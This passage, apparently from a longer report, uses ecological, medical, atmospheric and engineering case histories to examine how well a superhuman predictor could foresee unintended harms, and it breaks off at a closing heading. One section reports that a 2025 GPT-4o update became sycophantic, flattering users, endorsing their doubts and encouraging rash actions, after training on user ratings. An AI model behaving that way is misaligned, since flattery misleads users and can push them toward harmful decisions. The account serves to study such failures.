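Scientists had described the shrimp's daily migration, the key fact in this case, before anyone stocked the lakes above Flathead. Spencer and colleagues cite a 1960 study of it in the Great Lakes. The explanation of what made Kootenay Lake unusual appeared in 1972, before the last stocking in 1975. A superhuman predictor that had read this literature could almost certainly have recognised that kokanee might starve. The speed and size of the collapse would have been harder to predict.

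Even afterwards, experts could predict only some of the effects that followed. In 1991 Spencer and colleagues expected fish that feed near the bottom, such as lake trout, to benefit from the shrimp, but said they did not know how native bull trout would fare. Flathead Beacon's *A 'Story of Invasions'* (2013) reports that lake trout boomed and replaced bull trout as the lake's top predator. Spencer and colleagues also attributed a small rise in algae to extra nutrients, but Flathead Lake Biological Station's *Flathead Lake Trophic Cascade* now attributes it to the shrimp eating the animals that graze on algae.

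### Macquarie Island

Sailors brought cats to Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, in about 1820. Rabbits arrived in 1878 and badly damaged the vegetation. In 1978 managers released the myxoma virus, which kills rabbits. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*, rabbit numbers fell from 130,000 to about 20,000, and the vegetation largely recovered. The cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, so managers eradicated them by 2000. Rabbit numbers then rose sharply, and the rabbits stripped large areas of vegetation again.

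Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues blamed the increase in rabbits on the removal of the cats in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (2009). Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that other changes could explain the increase. Rabbits had flourished alongside cats before 1978. The laboratory that supplied the virus made its last batch in October 2000, and managers used the remaining stock over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. Twenty years of plant regrowth had also given the rabbits plenty to eat.

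In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues then repeated their analysis using the number of rabbits that staff had shot with virus-soaked pellets each year. The absence of cats still accounted for about 20,000 or 40,000 extra rabbits, depending on which population estimates they used. They suggested that cats had not controlled the rabbits earlier because the cats had plenty of seabirds to eat. By 1997, seabirds were scarce and rabbits had become the cats' main food.

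This analysis can't fully separate the causes. It includes the cats only as present or absent, so the effect attributed to their removal could be due to anything else that changed around 2000, including a less effective virus. Both explanations are plausible and may be partly right.

The planners recognised in their 1996 plan for eradicating the cats that rabbits might increase, and they budgeted for more virus. Bergstrom and colleagues reply that the plan mentioned this possibility in only one sentence and was concerned mainly with seabirds. They argue that if managers had expected such a large increase, they would have prepared other controls as soon as they learned that virus production would end.

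No study of the food web could have shown that a laboratory would stop making the virus, and Dowding and colleagues say that nobody knew this when the eradication began. A planner could still have asked what would happen if the only supplier stopped. The model included cats, rabbits and plants but not the laboratory.

The eradication also did some good. Grey petrels bred on the island in 2000 for the first time in more than 80 years. Managers later tried to remove the rabbits, rats and mice together. They began dropping poison bait from helicopters in 2010, but bad weather stopped them, and hundreds of scavenging birds had already died from eating bait or poisoned carcasses. Because of those deaths, the managers released a different rabbit virus before trying again in 2011. The virus killed most of the rabbits, which left fewer poisoned carcasses for birds to eat. In all, more than 2,000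 birds died before the managers declared the island free of all three pests in 2014.

### China's sparrow campaign

In 1958 China's government began a national campaign to exterminate sparrows because they ate grain. People destroyed nests and banged pots to keep the birds flying until they fell from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years. But sparrows also eat insects, which make up as much as 70–80% of their chicks' diet. Insect outbreaks followed, and in 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests.

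Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimated the damage from the sparrow campaign by comparing counties before and after it began. Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so they used modern sightings and environmental data to score how well each county suited the birds. For each standard deviation increase in the score, rice output fell by an extra 5.3% and wheat by 8.7%. They calculate that the campaign reduced rice and wheat output by about 27 million tons, roughly a fifth of the output lost during the famine of 1959–1961.

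Frank and colleagues also attribute nearly two million deaths to the campaign against sparrows, out of an estimated 16.5 to 45 million in the famine. This figure includes the effects of both crop losses and government policy. Officials mistakenly expected the campaign to increase harvests, so they took more grain from the counties best suited to sparrows just as harvests there fell. The researchers think it unlikely that the loss of sparrows alone would have caused so many deaths.

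The evidence for crop losses is stronger than the evidence for deaths. Averaged over 1958–1961, the estimated effect of the sparrow score on death rates is smaller than its own standard error, although there is a clear rise in 1960. A simpler comparison shows significantly more deaths over the whole period in counties above the median score than in those below it. There are no systematic records of insect outbreaks, so the link from sparrows to insects to crops remains partly an inference. Sweet potato output did not fall in the same way, which supports this link because sweet potatoes grow underground and are less exposed to locusts. However, the government also let farmers grow more of them after 1960.

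Scientists had warned that sparrows eat pests. The biologist Zhu Xi told the government that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered insect outbreaks and had to import new birds. But *近代以來“麻雀問題”的全球化與滅雀運動* (耿, 2023), a history of sparrow killing around the world, reports that the leading ornithologist Zheng Zuoxin publicly supported the campaign in January 1956. Zheng acknowledged that sparrows ate insects while raising their young, but wrote that they did far more harm than good over the year. *除四害 麻雀遭殃* (China in Perspective, 2015), a popular essay, says that he had earlier advised an agriculture official to prevent sparrow damage rather than eliminate the birds. It adds that many scientists at a 1956 meeting did not want to speak because the campaign was the leadership's policy.

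Evidence from abroad was also mixed. Americans had imported sparrows in the 1850s to eat caterpillars, but in 1889 the US Department of Agriculture recommended exterminating them, according to 耿. So experts knew the mechanism, but nobody had good data on what would happen if a whole country lost its sparrows. A planner who gave Zhu Xi even a 10% chance of being right had a strong reason to try the policy in a few counties first. Sparrows flying in from neighbouring counties might have hidden some of the harm, so the trial would have needed to cover a large area and several harvests.

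### How often biological control goes wrong

Biological control has a more complete record than these famous failures. It means releasing a natural enemy of a pest, such as an insect that eats a weed. In 2014 Max Suckling and René Sforza reviewed 512 agents released against weeds and found that more than 99% had no known significant harmful effect on other plants.

The worst exceptions were a moth that attacks native cacti and a weevil that attacks native thistles. Tests before the weevil's release in North America in the late 1960s showed that it could feed on native thistles, but officials gave little weight to native plants of no commercial value. Suckling and Sforza judged that regulators would not permit either release today.

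Researchers now test a biocontrol agent on the target weed's closest relatives first, then on more distant plants. The ecologist Robert Pemberton checked the reasoning behind this method in 2000, using 117 agents established in the United States and the Caribbean. Fifteen of them fed on a total of 41 native plants, 40 of which were close relatives of the target weeds. The direct danger was therefore highly predictable without a model of the whole ecosystem. Testing and stricter rules let planners reject insects with broad diets.

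The record is worse for predators that eat many kinds of prey. Officials released the rosy wolfsnail on Pacific islands to control giant African snails, and it helped wipe out dozens of native snail species. The 99% figure also accounts only for known harm, and not every agent was monitored closely.

An insect that eats only its target weed can still have indirect effects. In the 1970s, officials in North America released two species of gall fly against spotted knapweed, an invasive plant. The flies became very numerous but did not control the weed. Deer mice learned to eat the flies' larvae, which spend the winter in the weed's seed heads. In 2006, Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway reported that where larvae were plentiful, there were over three times as many mice with signs of infection by a hantavirus dangerous to people. Tests of the flies' diet could not have revealed this danger, because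 the flies ate only what the planners intended.

### Can better forecasting predict an intervention?

Most ecological forecasts predict what will happen if people leave a system alone. In 2025 Freya Olsson and co-authors analysed more than 100,000 forecasts of conditions up to 30 days ahead in seven US lakes. Only 10 of 29 models beat simple baselines for water temperature, and 6 of 15 for dissolved oxygen. These quantities are much easier to predict than the long-run effect of a new species. Some populations also fluctuate chaotically, which further limits forecasts of their exact size.

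Forecasts of interventions have been more successful in the laboratory, where researchers can run many trials. In 2020 Daniel Maynard and co-authors used a limited number of experiments with plants, algae and microscopic animals to predict, with high accuracy, which other combinations of species would coexist and in what numbers. In 2022 Mayank Baranwal and co-authors trained a neural network on communities drawn from 25 species of gut bacteria. It outperformed the standard ecological equations at predicting how communities would develop, partly because it could learn how a third species changes the interaction between two others.

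These results are good evidence that machine learning can predict indirect effects when it has data on many similar interventions. They also suggest that the uncertainty Yodzis found comes partly from a shortage of suitable experiments. Researchers can test hundreds of combinations of bacteria in a laboratory in a week, but a lake may take a decade to respond to a new species and may never return to its earlier state. Managers could have gathered some of the missing data by introducing the shrimp to ten isolated lakes and studying them for a decade before deciding about the other ninety.

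## Case histories: harms that appear only at scale or over time

A ten-year trial in ten lakes would probably reveal a harm that affects most lakes within a decade, but miss one that affects one lake in a thousand or takes thirty years to develop. Similarly, a product can pass every test, then do harm once millions of people use it or enough years have passed.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a product harms each user independently with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* users in a trial escape harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that a clean trial leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

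*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero.

If a product causes no harm in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harm is one per 1,000 uses. At that limit, ten million later uses would be expected to cause 10,000 harms. To lower the limit to one expected harm over those uses, the developer would need 30 million trials without harm, three times the number of later uses.

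The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later decisions, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 3,000 trials without harm, a forecaster who started by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely would expect about 3,300 harms in ten million uses. Another standard "neutral" assumption gives half as many. The paper recommends using everything one knows. If similar products typically harm one user in 100,000, about 100 harms might be a sensible forecast. A superhuman predictor could therefore learn much more from the same trials than a human statistician, provided the product resembles the earlier ones.

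The rule also assumes that testers would recognise the harm, and that each trial lasts long enough for it to appear.

### Extra heart attacks among ordinary ones

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. The decisive evidence of harm came from a trial of whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps, which Robert Bresalier and co-authors published in 2005.

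| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The drug caused roughly one extra event for every 140 patient-years, which is not especially rare. But heart attacks are already common in older people, so no doctor could tell which ones the drug had caused. If 1,000 such patients took it for six weeks, or 115 patient-years in all, researchers would expect 1.7 events at these rates, compared with 0.9 without the drug, a difference too small to notice.

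A trial needs about 65 events in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, according to a standard formula. At these rates that takes about 5,700 patient-years, which could mean 5,700 patients for one year or 1,900 for three. The longer trial is better at detecting a danger that develops slowly. Bresalier and co-authors reported that the groups differed only after 18 months. Critics disputed this, but if the delay was real, a one-year trial would have missed the danger however many patients it included.

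There had been earlier warnings. In 2000 Claire Bombardier and co-authors reported a trial of 8,076 arthritis patients, in which 0.4% of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. A mechanism by which rofecoxib could cause them was also known. In 1999 Garret FitzGerald and co-workers had found that drugs of this type suppress a substance that discourages blood clots but not one that promotes them.

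A superhuman predictor would very probably have connected these findings and asked for a placebo-controlled trial by 2000. David Graham of the FDA and his co-authors later estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because they multiplied measured risks by the number of people who had taken the drug.

### When the harm depends on the total

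Some harms depend on how much of a product everyone has used, not on any single use. Suppose factories release one unit a year of a gas that stays in the air for 50 years on average. After *t* years, the amount in the air is

50 × (1 − exp(−*t*/50)) units

The amount in the air is 1 unit after a year, 9 after ten years and 32 after fifty, and approaches 50. If damage begins at 20 units, it takes about 25 years to appear. Until then, testers could examine a billion spray cans without finding any harm. If the factories stop on the day the damage appears, the amount in the air takes 35 years to halve.

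Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, behave much like this. In 1971 James Lovelock found that the air contained about as much of one of them, CFC-11, as manufacturers had ever made. The chemist Sherwood Rowland wondered what would eventually happen to it, and took up the question with Mario Molina in 1973. In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (Rowland, 1995), he recalls that neither of them had significant experience with the chemistry of the atmosphere. Their reasoning, published in 1974, went roughly as follows:

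1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs. They don't absorb visible light, dissolve in rain or react with the substances that break down most other gases.
2. They drift upwards until, at a height of about 25 to 30 km, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. An average molecule takes decades to meet this fate.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂) and then gives it up to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which leaves the chlorine ready to start again.
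4. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules in this way, and industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

The warning was serious because the ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living cells. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone due to CFCs. Balloon measurements in 1975 closely matched the predicted amounts of CFC-11 at each height. Rowland and Molina had calculated that a CFC-11 molecule would last 40 to 55 years on average, and the best estimate two decades later was 50. This is one of the strongest cases for optimism about foresight, because two newcomers to the subject identified a global hazard from laboratory data and reasoning.

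### The ozone hole

Forecasts of ozone loss were modest. A 1982 evaluation by the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the world would lose 5–9% of its ozone over a century if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate (cited in Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014, *The Antarctic ozone hole*). Scientists expected the first signs of loss at a height of about 40 km.

In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone over their Antarctic station had already fallen by about 30%. Most of the loss was in the lower stratosphere, below 25 km, where no study had predicted much damage from chlorine.

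The models left out the chemistry of icy clouds. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally bound up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter, temperatures fall below −80°C and thin clouds form. The two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which the first spring sunlight splits into atoms. These atoms react with ozone to form chlorine monoxide (ClO). The usual destructive cycle needs free oxygen atoms to release the chlorine from ClO, and these are scarce when the sun is so low. But two ClO molecules can also join together, and weak sunlight breaks up the pair and frees the chlorine. This second cycle destroys 1–2% of the ozone per day, and by early October almost none remains between about 16 and 20 km.

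Explorers had reported these clouds around 1900, but nobody understood what they could do to ozone. NOAA's *Discovering the Cause of the Ozone Hole* attributes the surprise to how few researchers had studied reactions between gases and particles in the stratosphere.

The original forecast was right about the mechanism it included. Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, reports that ozone near 40 km had fallen by about 10%, as predicted. Scientists had foreseen the hazard and its cause but badly misjudged its size, place and timing. The 1974 warning was arguably enough for a planner deciding whether to release CFCs at all, since any mistake would last for decades. But a forecast of 5–9% ozone loss in a century gave far too little sense of how urgent it was to stop.

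Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, while scientists were still debating the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation in which emissions kept growing by 3% a year. By 2060 in the simulation, October ozone over Antarctica was less than a sixth of its 1960s level, and large losses had spread across the globe.

### A safe painkiller that killed vultures

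Diclofenac has been a common human painkiller since the 1970s and does not harm cattle. After the patent expired, Indian companies sold cheap versions, and by 1994 farmers were giving the drug to their animals. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) reports that India's vultures, which may have numbered more than 50 million, then declined by over 95% within a few years. The vultures lived on dead livestock and could strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes. People suspected a new disease, pesticides or deliberate poisoning by Western countries. In 2004 researchers traced the deaths to diclofenac. Vultures that ate meat with small residues of the drug died of kidney failure within weeks.

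Such a collapse can occur even if only a small share of carcasses are poisonous. Suppose a vulture feeds at 120 carcasses a year and one carcass in 200 contains a lethal dose. Its chance of surviving the year is 0.995^120, or about 55%. If few chicks replace the dead, about 5% of the population remains after five years.

With the vultures gone, carcasses rotted in the open, fed dogs and rats, or ended up in rivers. Frank and Sudarshan estimated the effect on people by comparing changes in places that suited the birds more and less, much as the study of China's sparrow campaign did. They used maps of where three vulture species had lived to sort 153 districts with complete death records from 1988 to 2005 into these two groups. Death rates in both groups had followed similar trends before 1994.

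In their preferred analysis, the increase in the death rate in 2000–2005 was 0.48 per 1,000 people larger in the suitable districts, a difference equal to 4.7% of the national rate. The standard error was 0.16, giving a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.8. They convert this into 104,386 extra deaths a year among 430 million people, although 0.48 per 1,000 of that population would be about 206,000.

The result also depends on choices in the analysis. With looser controls for regional trends, the estimate was 1.26 per 1,000. When Frank and Sudarshan included 324 districts and kept the stricter controls, the estimate fell to between 0.16 and 0.26, which they could not reliably distinguish from zero. The effect in urban areas was more robust, at about 0.6. Faecal bacteria in urban water also more than doubled relative to the comparison districts, which fits the proposed mechanism.

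Dalvi, Ganu and colleagues (2024), in *Did Vulture Decline Increase Death Rates in India?*, reanalysed the data and found no significant correlation between vulture habitat and rising death rates. They suspect that officials simply became better at recording deaths. Their evidence is that recorded death rates rose most where they had been lowest. But random errors in the early figures would produce the same pattern, so their correction for better recording may have removed a real effect. They accept that diclofenac killed the vultures and that people's health may have suffered, but think the data are too poor to estimate by how much.

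The Pulitzer Center reports that an earlier estimate, from a 2008 paper that covered only rabies, attributed more than 47,000 deaths between 1992 and 2007 to the extra dogs. Some human harm is likely, but the death toll remains very uncertain.

Feeding meat from treated cattle to a few vultures would have revealed the danger to them, which no number of trials on cattle or people could have done. Frank and Sudarshan suggest that India might have avoided the collapse by testing new chemicals on at least the keystone species. A superhuman predictor would have had a good chance of proposing this, because it only needed to identify which animals would eat the treated cattle, not foresee how the collapse would affect dogs, rivers and human deaths.

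### A chatbot update that did well in its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a model update increased sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

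Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

People often enjoy agreement, so the fault looked like a success in the user trial, and adding more users would only have made this misleading result look more certain. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

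OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. At that scale, a harm to one user in 100,000 would affect 5,000 people in a week. By the rule of three, a trial would need 300,000 users without a single case to rule out that rate. OpenAI's account does not estimate how many people were harmed, and the company has an interest in presenting the episode as a problem that it quickly solved. Still, OpenAI recognised the fault within about three days because it could watch how people used the model. It could then reverse the change quickly by replacing every copy at once, whereas nobody could recall CFCs that had already been released.

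This failure should have been fairly easy to predict. OpenAI notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and a stronger predictor could have tested the model in thousands of simulated conversations with users who were mistaken, angry or about to do something rash. Simulation would be less reliable for effects that take years to appear, such as emotional dependence, because in 2025 nobody had spent many years confiding in a capable chatbot.

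### What better prediction could shorten

In two of these cases, people lost years because they did not know what to test. Once someone suspected diclofenac, researchers could test its effect on vultures within weeks. Chemists could study chlorine compounds on ice in a laboratory without waiting for an ozone hole. A superhuman predictor that searched systematically for mechanisms might have suggested both experiments a decade earlier. It might also have calculated the reactions on ice directly. But a simulation of the atmosphere would have revealed the hole only if it included the clouds.

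Faster monitoring would have helped as well. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on NASA's satellite measurements, describe a series of delays:

- In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites confirmed his low readings. NASA was processing its data about nine months late, so nobody there could answer.
- When NASA processed the October 1983 data in June 1984, its software flagged many Antarctic values as unreliable because they were far outside the expected range.
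- The team noticed the problem within hours. But the ground station at the South Pole had reported normal ozone, apparently because of an operator's error, and the team waited for the next season's readings to settle the matter.

A system that processed the data immediately and cross-checked every station could probably have detected the ozone loss more than a year sooner. It might have done so several years sooner, because October ozone over Farman's station had been falling since the late 1970s. Even then, decades' worth of CFCs were already in the air. Monitoring can limit a slow harm, but only after the harm has begun.

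Greater intelligence can't make a slow illness appear sooner. Suppose a product causes an illness after five years and its use doubles every year. By the time the first users fall ill, 32 times as many people are using it. A predictor could avoid the wait if it knew an early sign of the illness, such as a change in the blood within days. Past patients' records can show which signs are reliable for a familiar disease, but no such records exist for a new kind of harm, so the predictor would have to rely on its understanding of the mechanism.

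A planner who doubts this understanding can instead limit the product to a small group until enough time has passed. This delays the benefits for everyone else, and a small group can still miss rare harms. Even if all 10,000 early users are well after five years, the rule of three allows for up to 3,000 illnesses among the next ten million.

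## Does greater capability reduce surprises or move them?

Better methods can make a familiar activity safer, but they also encourage people to attempt things nobody has done before. Records covering several decades show both effects. Surprises became rarer in commercial aviation and weather forecasting while people kept doing much the same thing, but large bridges have sometimes failed unexpectedly when engineers extended a successful method too far.

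### Fewer crashes from more complex aircraft

In 1959 commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. By 1969 they had fewer than five, and the rate is still falling. IATA (2026), an airline association, counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

Aircraft became much more complex over this period. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations. The table gives the latest ten-year average for each.

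| Generation | First in service | Main new technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers carry out the pilot's commands and can limit any that would take the aircraft outside its safe range of speeds and angles. Fatal accidents in which the crew lose control in flight are 91% rarer in fourth-generation airliners, which have these limits, than in third-generation ones.

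The generations flew mostly in different decades, so part of the improvement came from better training, airports and regulation. The third and fourth generations both fly today, but the difference between them may partly reflect which airlines can afford newer aircraft. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Still, the added complexity did not make flying more dangerous overall.

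Much of the progress came from feedback. Investigators study crashes, and pilots report their own mistakes and near misses. From the 1980s, airlines also trained crews to communicate better. This learning is incomplete. IATA found that only 63% of accident investigations from 2019 to 2023 produced the report that international rules require.

New automation has also caused new kinds of accident. Boeing gave its 737 MAX software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Airbus's accident statistics and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) leave out the crash of Air India Flight 171, which killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet classified its cause, although IATA counts it.

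Aviation differs from many risky activities because airlines repeat almost the same action tens of millions of times a year. Airliners also cruise at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s. Engineers have therefore had decades to find rare faults in a fairly stable activity.

### A day of forecast per decade

Bauer (2015) reports that weather forecasts three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, by Simmons and Hollingsworth, reports a similar gain over an earlier decade.

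How much weather forecasts have improved recently depends on the measure. *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, says that the centre's forecasts improved more in 2025 than in any year for over a decade. Its AI system had errors 5–15% smaller than its physics-based model for most variables, and could forecast rain up to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. But Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found no clear recent gain in the number of days before the forecast pattern of air pressure falls below an 80% match with the real one, a measure the centre has followed since 1981. They attribute this partly to natural variation between years. By another measure, six-day forecasts had their lowest error yet.

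Satellites, faster computers and better models produced most of the long-run gain in weather forecasting, and forecasters could test each change against the next day's weather. Haiden and colleagues describe an upgrade in November 2024 that made the ensemble's forecasts differ more from one another. This improved the forecasts overall but made some too extreme, and forecasters planned to reduce the effect in a later version.

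Someone who uses better predictions to do something new has to answer unfamiliar questions, and acting on the answers changes the system they are trying to predict. A weather forecaster has neither problem, because the question is the same every day and the forecast doesn't change the weather.

### Bridges that outgrew their design methods

In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* summarises the sequence they noticed among major bridges.

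| Year | Bridge | Type | Neglected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Iron beams with ties | Sideways buckling of the beams |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Truss | Force of the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of compressed parts |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Flutter |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Small flaws in shape and stresses left by welding |

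Sibly and Walker concluded that the designers had made the bridges as strong as accepted methods required. They attributed the failures to "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". An effect that hardly mattered in early bridges of each type became dominant as engineers built larger or more slender ones.

For example, suppose a beam's own weight uses 5% of its strength. If an engineer makes every dimension ten times larger, the beam weighs 1,000 times as much but can carry only 100 times as much, so its weight now uses 50% of its strength. At twenty times the original size, it would break under its own weight. Galileo described large ships and obelisks that broke after builders had scaled up smaller ones (American Institute of Steel Construction [AISC], 2006).

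The engineering historian Henry Petroski extended the pattern in American Scientist (2004), recalling that in the early 1990s he had expected a major bridge, most likely a cable-stayed one, to fail around 2000. No completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed, but Petroski counted as failures two footbridges that swayed alarmingly when they opened, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and London's Millennium Bridge in 2000. Their designers had ignored the small sideways push of each footstep. Once the bridges began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which increased the sway. Engineers had tested the Paris bridge with 150 people dancing on it, but the test did not reveal the problem.

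The evidence for a 30-year cycle is weak. Sibly and Walker offered the interval as a point for discussion. Neither footbridge fell, so counting them relaxes the original standard. Petroski excludes the Minneapolis bridge that collapsed in 2007 because its connecting plates were too thin. ICE's *Learning from failure* links a bridge collapse at Florida International University to calculation errors, poor checks and ignored warnings, which also makes it a different kind of failure. With so much freedom over what to count, someone could probably find a failure near any predicted date, including Petroski's next one, around 2030.

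The neglected effects are better established than the timing of the failures, though they don't fully explain every case. None of the Tay Bridge's individual spans was longer than engineers were used to, and the court of inquiry also blamed poor construction and maintenance. The Quebec Bridge's chief consulting engineer never visited the site.

Sibly and Walker suggested that each generation of engineers forgot why the previous one had been cautious. In the nineteenth century, John Roebling added diagonal cables to his suspension bridges to resist the wind. Later designers thought the cables were redundant and left them out. A superhuman predictor could remember every earlier reason for caution, and the bridge collapses they studied all had warning signs, so it might have prevented most of them. It would still have to recognise a neglected effect that had never mattered before.

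### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason to expect surprises to continue. In a 1984 book, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where faults interact in ways that operators can't anticipate or quickly understand, and where the effects spread before anyone can stop them. He called these "normal accidents", although they may be rare.

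His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open while an indicator light suggested that it had closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

Perrow thought that extra safety devices might not solve the problem, because they add new interactions. The political scientist Scott Sagan found examples in the history of US nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, armed bombers circled near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly to check whether a loss of contact with the station meant an attack. One of them crashed a few miles from the base in 1968. If a bomb had exploded, it could have destroyed the radar and been mistaken for an attack, the kind of false alarm the flights were partly meant to prevent.

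Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations that had few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations trained constantly, kept backups and rewarded people for reporting mistakes. In an emergency, they let the person who knew most take charge, whatever their rank.

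Perrow listed aircraft among the systems most prone to normal accidents, so the later fall in crash rates is strong evidence against a pessimistic reading of his theory. But the theory is hard to refute because it doesn't say how often such accidents should happen. The Berkeley evidence is limited too, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Those organisations' methods also depend on practice, such as the thousands of landings a carrier's crew can rehearse, and nobody can rehearse the first release of a new organism into the wild.

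Perrow also noticed that better aviation equipment let pilots fly in worse weather and denser traffic, which offset some of the safety gain.

### A simple model of the two effects

One equation can represent both the gain in foresight and the harder things people do with it:

expected accidents = novel consequential actions × chance of an unforeseen disaster per action

The figures in this table are invented, to illustrate how the equation works.

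| | Novel actions a year | Chance of disaster per action | Disasters a year | Deaths per disaster | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Foresight 10 times better, 5 times as many actions | 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Foresight 10 times better, 100 times as many actions | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
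| The same, with disasters 10 times as deadly | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Foresight 1,000 times better, 100 times as many actions | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |

Accidents become rarer only if foresight improves faster than novel actions multiply. If each year the number of novel actions doubles and the chance of an accident per action falls by a third, the number of accidents per year rises about tenfold in eight years.

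The same arithmetic applies to the recent aviation record, although most flights are not novel. By Boeing's count, the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, while departures rose by 22%. Multiplying 0.40 by 1.22 gives 0.49, and the number of fatal accidents did fall by about half. In the bridge record, the two factors may have roughly cancelled out. If one major failure of this kind happened in each generation while engineers built more and larger bridges, the chance of failure per bridge must have fallen.

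If a single disaster would end everything, the chance of having none matters more than the average number. Over 50 years, that chance is about 61% at an average of 0.01 disasters a year and under 1% at 0.1 a year.

The equation omits several effects. People learn from accidents they survive, which lowers the chance of the next one. A capable planner can replace a dangerous old practice with a safer new one, so novelty can also reduce risk. But a planner that has used up the easy opportunities may turn to actions that are harder to predict. And if many copies of one AI system overlook the same mechanism, they may all cause the same accident at once. Nobody has measured how quickly either factor would change with a superhuman planner, so we can't use the equation to predict whether accidents would increase.

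### Would a superintelligence run out of mistakes?

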